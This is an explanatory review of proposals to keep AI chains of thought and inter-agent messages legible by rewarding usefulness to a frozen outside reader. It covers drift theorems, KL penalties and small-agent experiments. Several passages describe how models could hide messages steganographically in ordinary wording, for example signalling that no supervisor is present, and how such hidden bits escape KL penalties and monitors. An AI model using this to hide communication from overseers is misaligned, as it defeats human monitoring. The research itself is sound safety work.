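# Training AI Messages to Be Useful to a Fixed Outside Reader: Does It Keep Them Readable?

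## What it means to train a message for a fixed outside reader

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and AI agents, write a lot of text for themselves and for each other. A model working on a hard problem writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and uses them to produce its answer. Models that work in teams write each other instructions, summaries and notes. This text starts out looking like human writing because the models learned language from human writing. Further training can change what the words mean and remove some of the grammar, so people who rely on the text to check what a model is doing may no longer be able to follow it.

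One proposed remedy is to train a message for a fixed outside reader. The model in training, called the writer, earns part of its reward when another model, the reader, can use what it wrote. The reader is not a copy of the writer, and its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) stay fixed while the writer trains. The hope is that the writer will keep using language that others already know, because the reader cannot adapt to the writer's habits.

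### Why ordinary training leaves the text free

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task. The model receives a prompt, such as a maths problem with a known answer, and writes several attempts, drawing each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its probabilities. A program gives each attempt 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in better-scoring attempts more likely, and the process repeats. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such a model as a policy, a rule for choosing the next action, and says the main difficulty is that one final reward supervises many tokens. If a correct attempt contains a garbled sentence, training reinforces that sentence along with the rest.

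Outcome-only reward depends only on whether the model's final answer is right. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) write the quantity this training maximises as a sum, over every chain of thought the model might produce, of the probability of that chain times the probability of the right answer given that chain. Two chains that lead to the right answer equally often therefore have the same expected reward, even if one is plain English and the other gibberish. Nothing in the reward depends on whether anybody other than the model could follow the chain. Sullivan and Koller conclude that this training puts no pressure on the chain at all, which is a little too strong, since a chain that helps the model reach the right answer gets more reward than one that doesn't.

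The text stays readable mostly because the model keeps habits learned from human writing. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, compares the likely result to the way the languages of isolated human populations grow apart. Developers who penalise long chains of thought to save money also push the model to compress its text. But a model whose final answers must be comprehensible cannot abandon human language altogether, and Schulz thinks using a second language alongside it would be inefficient.

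Some direct evidence suggests that a model's written reasoning can get worse while its answers get better. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, gave a small model outcome-only training on 40 reasoning tasks. On 17 of them, an outside model became less able to work out the answer from the reasoning. On a matrix-rearranging task, accuracy could improve while the written steps collapsed into a vague plan. Outcome-only training doesn't penalize vague reasoning, just as it doesn't penalize reasoning in a strange dialect.

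### Drift, private codes and hidden messages

Suppose one model inspects a warehouse and another drives the forklift. The inspector writes: "Pallet 12 is leaking. Move it to the cold room."

After some training the same message might read "12 leak leak, cold it." This is language drift, the movement of text away from human usage. Here only the form has drifted, and a patient outsider could still guess the meaning. Meaning can also drift while the grammar stays perfect, for example if "leaking" comes to cover any damaged pallet. The intent behind a sentence can drift too, for example if "Is pallet 12 leaking?" becomes an order to move it. Sullivan and Koller report drift in current commercial models and in a small model. The small model's working on a school maths problem is all in English, but the words no longer refer to the right things, and the cost of a dog is confused with the cost of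 grooming it.

Now suppose the message is "Pallet 12 is Tuesday." The inspector and the forklift driver both understand "Tuesday" to mean that the pallet is leaking and should go to the cold room. This is a private code, because only the writer and the intended reader share it. An outsider can see that the message is odd but can't work out what it means. Drift is different because it refers to how far the text has moved from human usage, not to who can still read it. Drifted text can become a private code if the intended reader keeps up with the changes.

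The final example is the message "Pallet 12 has a leak. Move it to the cold room." It is ordinary and true, but the two models use "has a leak" rather than "is leaking" to signal that no human supervisor is on the floor. This is steganography, the hiding of a message inside innocent text, and an outsider has no reason to look for it.

Schulz defines the categories somewhat differently. His "linguistic drift" includes a wholly new language, which counts here as a private code if an intended reader shares it. He also adds "alien reasoning", in which familiar words express concepts so foreign that a human is like a layperson reading a proof in abstract mathematics. In that case the thought itself is hard to translate, even though no code hides it.

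### The reader reward and the KL penalty

The proposal fits in one line:

total reward = task reward + λ × reader reward

The task reward is what the writer would earn without the reader reward, such as 1 for a correct answer. The reader reward depends on how well the fixed reader does with the writer's text, and the developer chooses the number λ. At λ = 0, the formula is ordinary outcome-only training. As λ grows, the writer gives up more of its own performance to be useful to the reader when the two conflict.

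The simplest reader reward is 1 if the reader answers correctly from the text and 0 otherwise. *Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) uses this form in RLTR, the closest existing method, where a frozen model has to finish the writer's half-completed reasoning. The alternative is the log-probability that the reader assigns to the right answer, which gives credit for partial progress. A commenter on the forum post *neuralese is actually probably good for alignment* notes that reinforcement learning can use this directly as its reward. A text that lifts the reader's probability of the right answer from 2% to 20% raises the log-probability from about −3.9 to −1.6, even though the reader would still usually answer incorrectly and the simpler reward would usually be 0. However, the developer needs access to the reader's probabilities, which companies often do not expose for their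 strongest models.

Yu and colleagues ran into this limit and settled on a variant. Their total reward is the outcome reward plus α times a score from an outside verifier, gpt-4o-mini. They first delete the answer from the writer's reasoning so the verifier can't copy it. The verifier then answers twice, once from the question and the reasoning together and once from the reasoning alone, and the score is 1 if the two answers agree. A chain that leads the verifier to the same wrong answer both times also scores 1, so this score favours self-contained reasoning whether or not it is correct.

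Developers already have a common tool against drift, the KL penalty (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler). It charges the writer for departing from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the writer from before reinforcement learning began. For each text, the charge is

β × (log of the writer's probability for the text − log of the reference model's probability for it)

where β sets the price. Averaged over the texts the writer produces, the part in brackets is the KL divergence between the two models. If training has made some odd sentence a hundred times more likely than it was, using that sentence costs about 4.6 β.

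The penalty works well against "12 leak leak, cold it", to which the reference model would assign a very low probability, but much less well against "has a leak". If the reference model assigns the two phrasings equal probability, always choosing the one that carries the signal adds only 0.69 β per message to the penalty, far less than one very strange word would. Schulz argues more generally that the penalty may restrain visible changes of language while making steganography more likely, because it misses shifts of meaning inside conventional sentences. A reader reward penalizes ordinary sentences that leave the reader stuck, but not unusual ones that the reader can use.

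Sullivan and Koller also use KL divergence to define drift itself, but they measure from the distribution of human language rather than from an earlier copy of the model. Because nobody can compute that distribution, their definition is useful for proofs, but developers can't apply it in practice as they can the KL penalty.

### Who uses the message

The formula doesn't specify who uses the writer's text to do the task, and this matters a good deal. The clearest example is the referential game, a standard experiment in emergent communication, the field that studies how artificial agents develop languages by solving problems together. Brandizzi (2023), in *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, traces the game to the philosopher David Lewis in 1969. A speaker sees a target image, perhaps a pencil, and sends a message. A listener sees the target among several other images, the distractors,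 and has to use the message to pick it out. With three distractors, guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, so a higher success rate shows that the message carried information. In other versions, the listener reconstructs the target instead of choosing it, or may ask the speaker for more information.

Much of this research studies what agents invent when they start with no language. Another branch starts with agents that already use a human language such as English, and the term "drift" makes sense only in that branch.

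If the listener's weights are frozen, the game is an example of the *sole-reader arrangement*, in which only the fixed reader uses the message. Task reward and reader reward are then the same. A message the reader cannot use gets no reward, so a convention has no value unless the reader already responds to it.

In the *partner arrangement*, a co-trained reader, which learns alongside the writer, uses the message to do the task, and the fixed reader only supplies a score. In the warehouse example, the forklift driver would also be learning, and a frozen third model would be quizzed on each note. A message can then score well with the fixed reader through its plain content and still carry extra information to the co-trained reader.

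A chain of thought belongs to the *self-reading arrangement*, where the writer consumes its own text. The fixed reader again only supplies a score. Because the writer and the consumer are the same network, the consumer changes with every training step and also learns any shorthand the writer drifts into. Yu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both use this arrangement, which matters most for monitoring.

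### Legible, faithful, monitorable

A reader reward trains for legibility, which is how well someone other than the writer can follow the text. Legibility is separate from faithfulness, though the two are easy to confuse. Text is faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer. For example, "Pallet 12 is leaking, so I will have it moved" is legible, but it is not faithful if the inspector would have ordered the move even without a leak.

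*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* tests whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by cutting the chain short or inserting mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same, the model had probably already settled on it and the chain had no effect. In these tests, how much models used their chains varied greatly between tasks. Yu and colleagues describe two opposite failures. A third party may be able to check every step of a chain that had no effect on the answer, or the answer may depend heavily on steps too vague to check. Monitoring needs text that is both legible and faithful, as *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* also argues.

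A reader reward encourages different kinds of text depending on what the developer asks the reader to do. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) ask the reader to use the chain to predict what the writer would output if the input were different. This rewards text that is informative about the writer, whereas RLTR rewards text that is informative about the problem.

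Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell, from the available evidence, what a model is doing or will do. Schulz argues that it does not require complete faithfulness. A chain of thought may contain irrelevant filler, as long as the model cannot carry out dangerous reasoning without the monitor catching it. He also distinguishes chains that humans can understand from chains that other language models can understand. Following earlier work, he calls the second property automatability. A reader reward encourages something close to automatability, but only for the particular model that does the reading.

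### Where the proposal came from

An early version appeared in a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows rather than what a human would find believable. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that the contest drew 197 proposals, and that one family of them rewarded the reporting model when its answers were useful to a second AI. This second AI learned during training, so it was a co-trained reader. The organisers' first counterexample was steganography, in which the reporting model could vary its phrasing and syntax to pass large amounts of information to the second AI without changing what its answers meant to a human.

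One contestant took up that objection in the forum post *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts*. The post argues that separately trained models should agree on what human words mean but have no reason to agree on how to hide information in them. It therefore proposes having one AI write a note and a different AI decode it and continue the work, though it concedes that the models' hidden conventions would eventually converge. Its sequel, *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages*, raises the same worry about training two models end to end, where the mismatch helps at first but the pair then settles on a shared hidden protocol. It proposes saving frozen checkpoints of both models and penalising any passage that either checkpoint would have been unlikely to produce. The checkpoints are fixed, but they score probability rather than usefulness, so the method is closer to a KL penalty than to a reader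 reward.

In forum comments on chains of thought, one commenter suggested having an independent model judge each reasoning step, since a different model would not understand the writer's jargon and should mark the step invalid, but warned that penalising jargon drives a model towards steganography. Another proposed requiring that old checkpoints and differently trained models all be able to continue the writer's chain. Schulz credits Daniel Kokotajlo with suggesting that different models write different parts of a chain, and describes a more exact design by Biddulph, who wrote the forum post *5 ways to improve CoT faithfulness*. In this design, called "incremental steering", a trainable planner begins the reasoning and a frozen planner takes over at a random point. Training adjusts only the last step before the handover, so it reinforces only habits that help the frozen model continue. Nobody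 had implemented it when Schulz wrote in October 2025.

Schulz argues that frozen models cannot learn new encodings, so other models must communicate with them in terms humans understand. The premise is true by construction, but the conclusion also assumes that people can read whatever a frozen model can use. A network may respond usefully to strings that mean nothing to people, and training will reinforce such strings if they earn the reward.

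## Theory: what a reader reward can and cannot rule out

Sullivan and Koller give the first formal proofs about language drift. Their proofs cover training without a reader reward but are simple enough to redo with one.

### Defining drift

Sullivan and Koller treat a model as a probability distribution. Given a prompt x, the model π assigns a probability to every possible pair of a chain of thought and an answer. Human language is another such distribution, P. The drift of the model is

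LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

To compute the drift, one would sample a chain and an answer as a person would write them, take the log of the human probability of that text minus the log of the model's probability of it, and average over many samples. A model that writes exactly as people do has a drift of zero. It matters a lot that the samples come from people rather than from the model.

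The proofs also assume that the vocabulary and text lengths are finite. They further assume that people and models give every possible text, including wrong answers to easy sums, a nonzero probability.

### The three theorems

*Drift has no upper limit under outcome-only training.* Sullivan and Koller count any sequence of models as a training run if the expected reward never falls. One such sequence blends the starting model with an extreme model, giving the starting model less and less weight. For each prompt, the extreme model always writes the chain that people are least likely to write, then gives the right answer. The expected reward never falls because the extreme model is always right. But the probability of every other chain shrinks towards zero while people go on writing those chains, so the log ratio in the definition grows without limit.

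*Under supervised fine-tuning, drift has a finite limit.* This training teaches a model to reproduce example texts, including their chains of thought. The proof splits the distance between human language and the model into two parts. The distance from human language to the examples is constant because the examples don't change. The distance from the examples to the model can't exceed its starting value because the training loss never rises. If the model stopped producing some kind of text found in the examples, its loss would increase.

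But the limit may be very large. It depends on the largest ratio, over all possible texts, of how likely people are to write a text to how likely it is to appear in the examples. If the examples almost never contain some common human style, that ratio is very large. Sullivan and Koller also accept that a particular fine-tuning run may drift further than a particular reinforcement learning run.

*Any cap on drift also caps the reward.* A perfect scorer gives wrong answers zero probability, but people sometimes write wrong answers, so its drift is infinite and exceeds any cap. Mixing a little of the perfect scorer into the best-scoring model allowed under a cap raises the reward, so the mixture must exceed the cap. A looser cap therefore always makes some extra reward available, and Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't prevent drift while also maximising reward.

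### A clear sentence can count as extreme drift

By this definition, a model that is always clear can drift ten times as far as one that writes gibberish half the time. Suppose people phrase an instruction in 1,000 equally common ways, all of them clear. One model uses one of these phrasings 99.9% of the time and spreads the remaining 0.1% over the others. Its drift is about 6.9 (in natural logs, as throughout), and grows without limit as the 0.1% shrinks. A second model writes like a person half the time and writes gibberish the other half. Its drift is about 0.69, because every human phrasing keeps half its usual probability.

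KL divergence in this direction rises when a model stops writing texts that humans write, and it hardly depends on what the model writes instead. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) calls this property "mass-covering", meaning that the divergence penalises a model for failing to cover all the solutions in the reference distribution. Sullivan and Koller compare their definition to a measure of forgetting in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which found that the KL divergence from a base model to its fine-tuned version predicts how much the model forgets. In a small image-classification experiment, this direction predicted forgetting slightly better than the reverse one (R² of 0.96 against 0.93). It makes sense as a measure of forgetting, since a model that has dropped 999 phrasings has forgotten something, but dropping them hasn't made the model's text hard to read.

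The proof about outcome-only training has the same problem. It uses the chain that people are least likely to write, but no step depends on that choice. Drift still goes to infinity if the proof uses the clearest and most common human chain instead. The theorem allows a run that ends in gibberish, which is the real worry, but infinite drift is also compatible with a model that writes clear, plain English in one fixed wording.

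Models do collapse onto a few wordings in practice. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows how with a toy model that writes three-token sequences, of which 9 out of 27 are correct. As the KL penalty weakens, the trained model comes to put more than 99% of its probability on a single correct sequence. By Sullivan and Koller's definition, this is extreme drift, whether or not anyone can read the sequence.

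### How much reward does a cap cost?

Sullivan and Koller concede that in the theorem about caps, the drift can be entirely in the answers, with the chains of thought unchanged. They still count this as language drift, and defend that with the example of a hard task on which people mostly write wrong reasoning and wrong answers. If a model keeps writing the same reasoning but now gives right answers, the words in the reasoning can no longer mean what they used to.

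That is a fair point about a model whose chains stay the same, but the model has another option. It can write the correct solutions that people occasionally write, and write them more often. The words then keep their meanings and only the frequencies change. In this case the drift depends on nothing except how often people and the model are right:

| People are right | Drift needed for the model to be right 99.9% of the time | Extra drift for each further tenfold cut in errors |
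|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 10% of the time | 5.9 | 2.1 |

So the trade-off can be very slight on tasks that people already do well, and steeper on hard ones. Sullivan and Koller ran no experiment on this theorem and say they have not established how steep the trade-off is in practice. They cite the DeepSeek team's report that a penalty on mixing languages made one of its models more readable but less accurate. However, they are unsure whether mixing languages counts as drift, since bilingual people do it too.

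The theorem also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Dymetman works in the opposite direction, from the trained model to the base model, which is also the direction of the KL penalty. If the base model is right with probability A, the closest model that is always right is the base model with its wrong outputs filtered out, and its KL divergence is −log A. The same reasoning applies with human language in place of the base model. If people are right 10% of the time, a model can get arbitrarily close to full reward at a divergence of 2.3. Even if people succeed once in a million attempts, the divergence is only 13.8, which is little for a chain of thought thousands of tokens long. A cap above that level does not reduce the reward a model can achieve.

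Training may or may not find the filtered solution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with a 0-or-1 reward, standard reinforcement learning ends at the fully rewarded model closest to the starting model. Sullivan and Koller accept this as a reason why outcome-only training permits drift but doesn't itself cause it. They expect drift mainly on tasks where the model has to discover behaviour it doesn't yet have. But the proof assumes that the family of models has a convenient shape. Dymetman's toy model could not represent the filtered solution, and it collapsed onto one sequence even though it could represent much closer approximations.

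### Adding the reader reward

A frozen reader gives each text the same score throughout training. The proof that drift is unlimited therefore still works, except that it uses the least human chain among those that earn the most reader reward, instead of the least human chain of all. It would work even if a perfect human judge scored every text for clarity, because the writer could still settle on one clear sentence. By this definition, no reader reward limits drift, however good the reward is.

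To see what a reader reward rules out, it helps to ask which texts can still earn full marks. Dymetman points out that a 0-or-1 reward gives every correct output the same score, so a writer that always repeats one of them scores the same as a writer that uses them all. A reader reward makes the set of correct outputs smaller, because the text now has to work for both the writer and the reader. That rules out "Pallet 12 is Tuesday", as well as reasoning so vague that only the writer can get an answer from it.

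A reader reward doesn't rule out text that looks like nonsense to people if the reader can decode it, and quite a lot of such text exists. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compress documents without regard for whether people could read the result. The models produced strings of symbols, emojis and fragments of several languages. University students answered fewer questions correctly from this text than from the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed high. Other models could often read it too. On one set of long documents, DeepSeek's model kept 96% of its normal accuracy with GPT-5.4's compressions, but only 74% with Kimi's. Zhu and colleagues got this text by prompting alone, so a writer model would need little training to produce it.

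The KL penalty offers some protection here. Llama 3 8B's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for each token, rose from 9.6 on the original passages to 177 on the compressed ones. The average log-probability per token therefore fell by about 2.9 nats. That is a large penalty per token, although compressed text also has fewer tokens to penalize.

### Ten spare bits

The other gap in the reader reward involves ordinary text. Suppose the warehouse inspector's report has ten places where either of two wordings would do, such as "is leaking" or "has a leak", and "move it" or "shift it", and no combination of these choices changes the reader's answer. Then all 2^10 = 1,024 versions of the report earn the same reader reward. Picking one of them conveys log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, enough to send any number from 0 to 1,023. More generally, M interchangeable messages leave room for log₂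 M spare bits, and a long chain of thought has far more than ten places where the wording is free.

This assumes that the reader reward is 1 or 0. If it is instead the log-probability the reader gives to the right answer, the 1,024 versions will usually score slightly differently. Sending the bits then carries a small penalty, λ times the difference in score, instead of none.

Whether the KL penalty penalizes the hidden bits depends on what information the reference model is given. If the reference model gives both wordings equal probability at all ten places, and the hidden bits look like coin flips to anyone without the secret, then the writer's reports have exactly the same distribution as the reference model's. The KL divergence is therefore zero, and no statistical test on the messages can detect the secret. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM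 Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) restates this condition as Cachin's classical standard for perfectly secure steganography.

In ordinary training, though, the reference model receives the same prompt as the writer. If something in the prompt determines the ten bits, each of the ten wording choices adds 0.69 β to the KL penalty, as the single signal did earlier, for a total of 6.9 β. With β at 0.01, the total is 0.07, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. So the KL penalty is zero only when the secret is missing from the reference model's prompt, and otherwise it is small. Dymetman notes that some recent work drops the penalty.

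A tie in the reward also means that training will fill the spare bits only if the reward goes up when somebody decodes them.

### Who could decode them

In the sole-reader arrangement, the frozen reader gives the same answer to all 1,024 versions, so the writer gains nothing by choosing between them. A private code only works if someone else learns to act on it. For example, the writer might start using "has a leak" to mean that no supervisor is around, and another agent might start acting on that meaning. A frozen reader can't learn to do this. If it doesn't understand "Tuesday" as code at the start, it still won't after a million more training steps, and the writer will lose reward every time it tries. The two therefore can't develop a new convention together. The writer can still look for quirks that the reader already has, though, and at least one speaker in the small-agent literature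 fooled its frozen listener.

This argument holds only as long as the reader stays frozen. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave a "teacher" model a preference for an animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on the numbers. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of the students preferred the animal more strongly than any student in a control group did, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different architectures, the effect was much weaker but still present, with 14% of students exceeding every control and a median gain of 2.5 points.

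The signal can also be very simple. In same-model tests with one family of models, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same overall frequencies, and 40% to 92% of the effect remained. A developer who updates the "fixed" reader on the writer's text may therefore teach it some of the writer's habits, including how often the writer picks one wording over another.

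The partner arrangement is much less safe, because the forklift driver can learn what "has a leak" signals. If acting on the signal raises the task reward, training reinforces both sending and decoding it. The pair has a reason to hide the information only if saying it openly is penalized, for example by a length penalty or a monitor that flags the content. Otherwise, a plain sentence would work just as well.

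Testing whether the message is useful won't necessarily expose the signal. Anwar and colleagues prove that hidden information unrelated to the test question doesn't show up in the steganographic gap, their measure of how much more a message helps those who can decode it than those who can't. A watermark that identifies the company behind a model is one example. For the same reason, a quiz about which pallet is leaking would miss a signal about supervisors.

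In the self-reading arrangement, the writer is also the reader, so each training step can change both how it encodes information and how it decodes it. Ten spare bits could hold an intermediate result that the writer uses a few lines later. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) defines an "information gap" as the KL divergence between the writer's output distribution after a given chain of thought and a monitor's prediction of it. The gap is zero if the monitor is the writer itself. It may not be zero for a fixed outside reader, although Anwar and colleagues expect the gap to be a minor problem for current models, which are not yet good at hiding their reasoning.

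A reader reward can do more here than the ten-bit example suggests, if the developer scores the reader on the writer's actual output. The average log-probability that the reader gives to that output equals minus the sum of the information gap and the writer's remaining uncertainty about its output. Hidden bits therefore lower the reward when they push the output in a direction the reader doesn't predict. The writer can still use hidden bits to reach an output that the reader already predicts from the plain text, but that is fairly harmless.

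The bigger limitation is that the reward covers only what the reader is asked to predict. If the reader has to predict only the answer to a maths problem, the reward puts no pressure on the model to keep the parts of the chain that affect a later tool call readable. Even information about the output may not help with the question an overseer cares about. Anwar and colleagues prove that a monitor needs such information to gain anything from the chain, but that having it is not sufficient. For instance, a reader might learn from the chain which function a program will call, but get no help judging whether the program cheats on its tests.

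## Small-agent experiments with one fixed listener

In theory, a frozen reader can't help a writer invent a new convention. Experiments from 2017 to 2020, with small networks that wrote one sentence at a time, give a first idea of how far this keeps the writer's language human. This literature calls the writer a speaker and the reader a listener.

### Translation as a game

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, trained one network to translate French sentences into English and another to translate that English into German. Each network first learns its task from translated TED talks. The two then train together on image captions in French and German, without seeing the English versions. The first network's reward increases with the probability the second assigns to the correct German caption, and the reward doesn't require the intermediate sentence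 to be English. The second network also keeps learning, so it is a co-trained reader.

The messages soon became much less like English. Lee, Cho and Kiela scored the English and German translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The German score rose from 16.3 to 24.5 while the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4. For a picture of an old man in a black jacket, the English message began "a old teaching black watching on the table table table", but the second network still produced a German sentence about an older man in black. In one run, the speaker wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions that called for "child", although no training text connected the two words.

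Lee, Cho and Kiela then added two scores to the reward, each from a pretrained network that took no part in the translation. A language model scored how probable the message was as English, much as a KL penalty would. An image ranker scored how well the message identified the picture it described. The ranker is in effect a fixed outside reader, which makes the game an example of the partner arrangement.

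| Reward | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the game) | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Task only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Task and image ranker | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Task and language model | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Task and both | 23.7 | 27.9 |

The fixed reader alone hardly improved the English. The gain of 1.8 BLEU points is about as large as the variation between runs. However, BLEU mostly counts matching words and phrases, so it may miss some corrections to meaning.

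Counting which words from the human translation the speaker reproduced shows more clearly what each score improved. Under task reward alone, the speaker produced "to" in only 22% of the places where the human translation had it. Adding the language model score raised that to 55%, but verbs stayed at about 18% and adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. Adding the image ranker brought verbs to 26% and adjectives to 33%. Similarly, the old man's caption became nearly grammatical with the language model but lost the colour of the jacket, which returned when the ranker was added. Lee, Cho and Kiela found no swaps like "punk" once both scores were in the reward. When the language model was trained on captions instead of Wikipedia, the combined reward brought the English score back to 26.2.

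### Putting the frozen listener in the game

In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020), a frozen listener plays the game itself. The speaker sees two cartoon scenes and describes one, and the listener must pick the scene described, so random guessing succeeds half the time. The scenes come from a set of 10,000, each with about six human captions, and many show two children called Mike and Jenny. When a human speaker chose the most helpful existing caption, human listeners picked correctly 97% of the time, even on the harder pairs.

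To train the fixed listener, Lazaridou and colleagues wrote a simple program that chose captions suited to telling two scenes apart. From the human-written captions of the target scene, it picked the one that shared the fewest words with the other scene's captions. The listener learned to find the target from these captions alone, and the researchers then froze its weights.

For comparison, one speaker and listener learned together from scratch, using 100 meaningless symbols. They succeeded 98% of the time on the harder pairs, but people who took the listener's place scored 50%, no better than guessing.

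The other speakers started as captioning networks, which had learned from human captions to describe a single picture. Lazaridou and colleagues adapted them to the game in four main ways:

- Reward fine-tuning changes the whole captioner, with a KL penalty to hold it near its starting point.
- Multi-task training also changes the whole captioner, but keeps training it on human captions during the game.
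- The "product of experts" reranker leaves the captioner frozen. The captioner proposes 20 captions, and a small added network learns to choose one by matching each caption against the pair of images.
- The "noisy channel" reranker also chooses among 20 captions from a frozen captioner, but it does so by estimating which image a listener would pick after each one.

Each speaker trained once with a co-trained listener and once with the fixed listener. The table shows the success rates of people and of the fixed listener in reading the messages for the harder pairs after training.

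| Speaker | People, after co-trained listener | People, after fixed listener | Fixed listener, after co-trained listener | Fixed listener, after fixed listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward fine-tuning with KL penalty | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Multi-task training | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Product of experts | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Noisy channel | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

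With human listeners, three speakers did better after training with the fixed listener and one did worse, for an average gain of about two percentage points. Lazaridou and colleagues collected 400 human judgements per speaker for the co-trained condition. If they collected as many for the fixed-listener condition, even the six-point gain could just about be due to chance.

Every speaker that trained with the fixed listener also did better with it than with people. Multi-task training shows this most clearly. When a multi-task speaker trained with a different listener, it scored 0.71 with both the fixed listener and people, so the fixed listener was a good stand-in for people as long as the speaker hadn't trained with it. Training with the fixed listener instead raised the speaker's score with that listener by nine points and lowered its score with people by three.

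The captioner scored 0.78 with people before it had played the game. Both methods that changed its weights ended below that score, even with the fixed listener, while both rerankers ended above it. In this experiment, freezing the speaker's own language helped people much more than freezing the listener did.

### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou and colleagues divide drift into structural, semantic and pragmatic, which roughly match the drift of form, meaning and intent in the warehouse examples.

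Structural drift is the loss of fluency and grammar. After reward fine-tuning without the KL penalty, the captioner produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the word. A separate language model can easily detect this drift. It assigned an average log-probability of about −9 to the original captioner's messages and −442 to messages like this one.

Semantic drift means a message no longer fits what it describes. The product-of-experts speaker sometimes used "tree" for the ground, as in "the tent is in the tree". Lazaridou and colleagues measured semantic drift with a model that estimates how probable a caption is for a given picture.

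Pragmatic drift is the difference between what the speaker expects a message to convey and what a person understands by it. No language model can measure it from the text alone, so the measure used was the gap between the co-trained listener's success and human success.

To see whether pragmatic drift can occur by itself, Lazaridou and colleagues removed the other two kinds of drift by having the reranker choose among the target picture's human-written captions (up to five). Every message was then fluent and true. One message was "Mike has a hat", but Mike had a hat in both pictures. People could only guess which one was meant, but the co-trained listener picked correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the two agents had come to use the sentence for something more specific, such as a yellow hat, or even for how bright the target image was.

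The gap grew as training adjusted more of the two networks:

| Parts of the agents that training adjusted | Co-trained listener | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's reranker | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| Reranker and speaker's image network | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| Reranker and both agents' image networks | 0.96 | 0.88 | +0.08 |

This is the spare-bits argument on a small scale. A choice among five captions can carry log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, but the listener needs only one to choose between two pictures. As in the warehouse example, a KL penalty would barely discourage such a choice.

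A fixed listener could not have learned a new meaning for "Mike has a hat". But Lazaridou and colleagues did not repeat this test with the fixed listener, so their results don't show how much of the gap it would have removed. A speaker might still have found captions that worked because of the listener's existing quirks.

### Taking advantage of a frozen partner

An earlier experiment shows how a speaker can keep its English and still learn habits that work only on its training partner. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to bargain over books, hats and balls. They froze the partner because updating both agents had led the agents away from human language. They also kept mixing in training on human dialogues. The agents could still converse with people, and most of the new sentences the team examined were fluent English.

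The bargaining skill transferred badly to people. Against the frozen partner, the trained agent averaged 7.1 points out of 10, compared with 5.4 for an agent that only imitated people. Against people, it averaged 4.3, compared with 4.7 for the imitator. People walked away from the trained agent more often, and a failed negotiation earned nothing. The agents that pursued a goal tended to repeat the same demand in new words, which worked better on the frozen model than on humans. The version that also simulated the rest of the conversation before each message sometimes opened with "I agree" and then made a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues think it had learned from the human data that partners rarely keep bargaining after those words. This is pragmatic drift with a frozen partner, and it came from a tendency the partner already had.

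Freezing the partner may not even keep the speaker's messages grammatical if the speaker is the one who interprets the reply. In *Dialog without Dialog Data*, Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2020) trained a network to identify a secret picture by asking a frozen network questions about it. In a game with nine pictures and nine questions, a questioner whose weights could all change during training found the picture 78% of the time, compared with 53% for a version designed to resist drift. But its questions had a perplexity of 40.7 under a model of human questions, compared with 2.6 for the more readable version.

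The frozen network gives an answer even when the question is gibberish. If its answers differ between pictures, the questioner can learn what they reveal about the picture, even if the exchange makes no sense to anyone else. When people gave the answers instead, the drifting questioner succeeded 45% of the time and the more readable one 69%. The more readable questioner differed in several ways, including its pretraining, and Cogswell and colleagues found that freezing its language module played only a minor part.

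A speaker can also adapt to frozen listeners by choosing what to mention. In *Know your audience*, Singh, Saxe and colleagues (2022) rewarded a speaker when one frozen listener identified a picture and another, which saw it only in grey, did not. They trained only a small connecting layer, so the captions stayed close to ordinary English. But "the yellow jacket with a black hood" became just "yellow", which is true and readable but leaves out most of what a person would want to know.

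### Seeded iterated learning

A speaker can also stay close to human language without any outside reader. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, returned to the translation game with a method based on how languages pass between generations:

1. Start with a "student" that has learned to translate from human data, and copy it to make a "teacher".
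2. Train the teacher on the game with a co-trained partner, for 4,000 steps in the main experiment.
3. Have the teacher translate many sentences.
4. Train the student to imitate those translations, but only for 200 steps.
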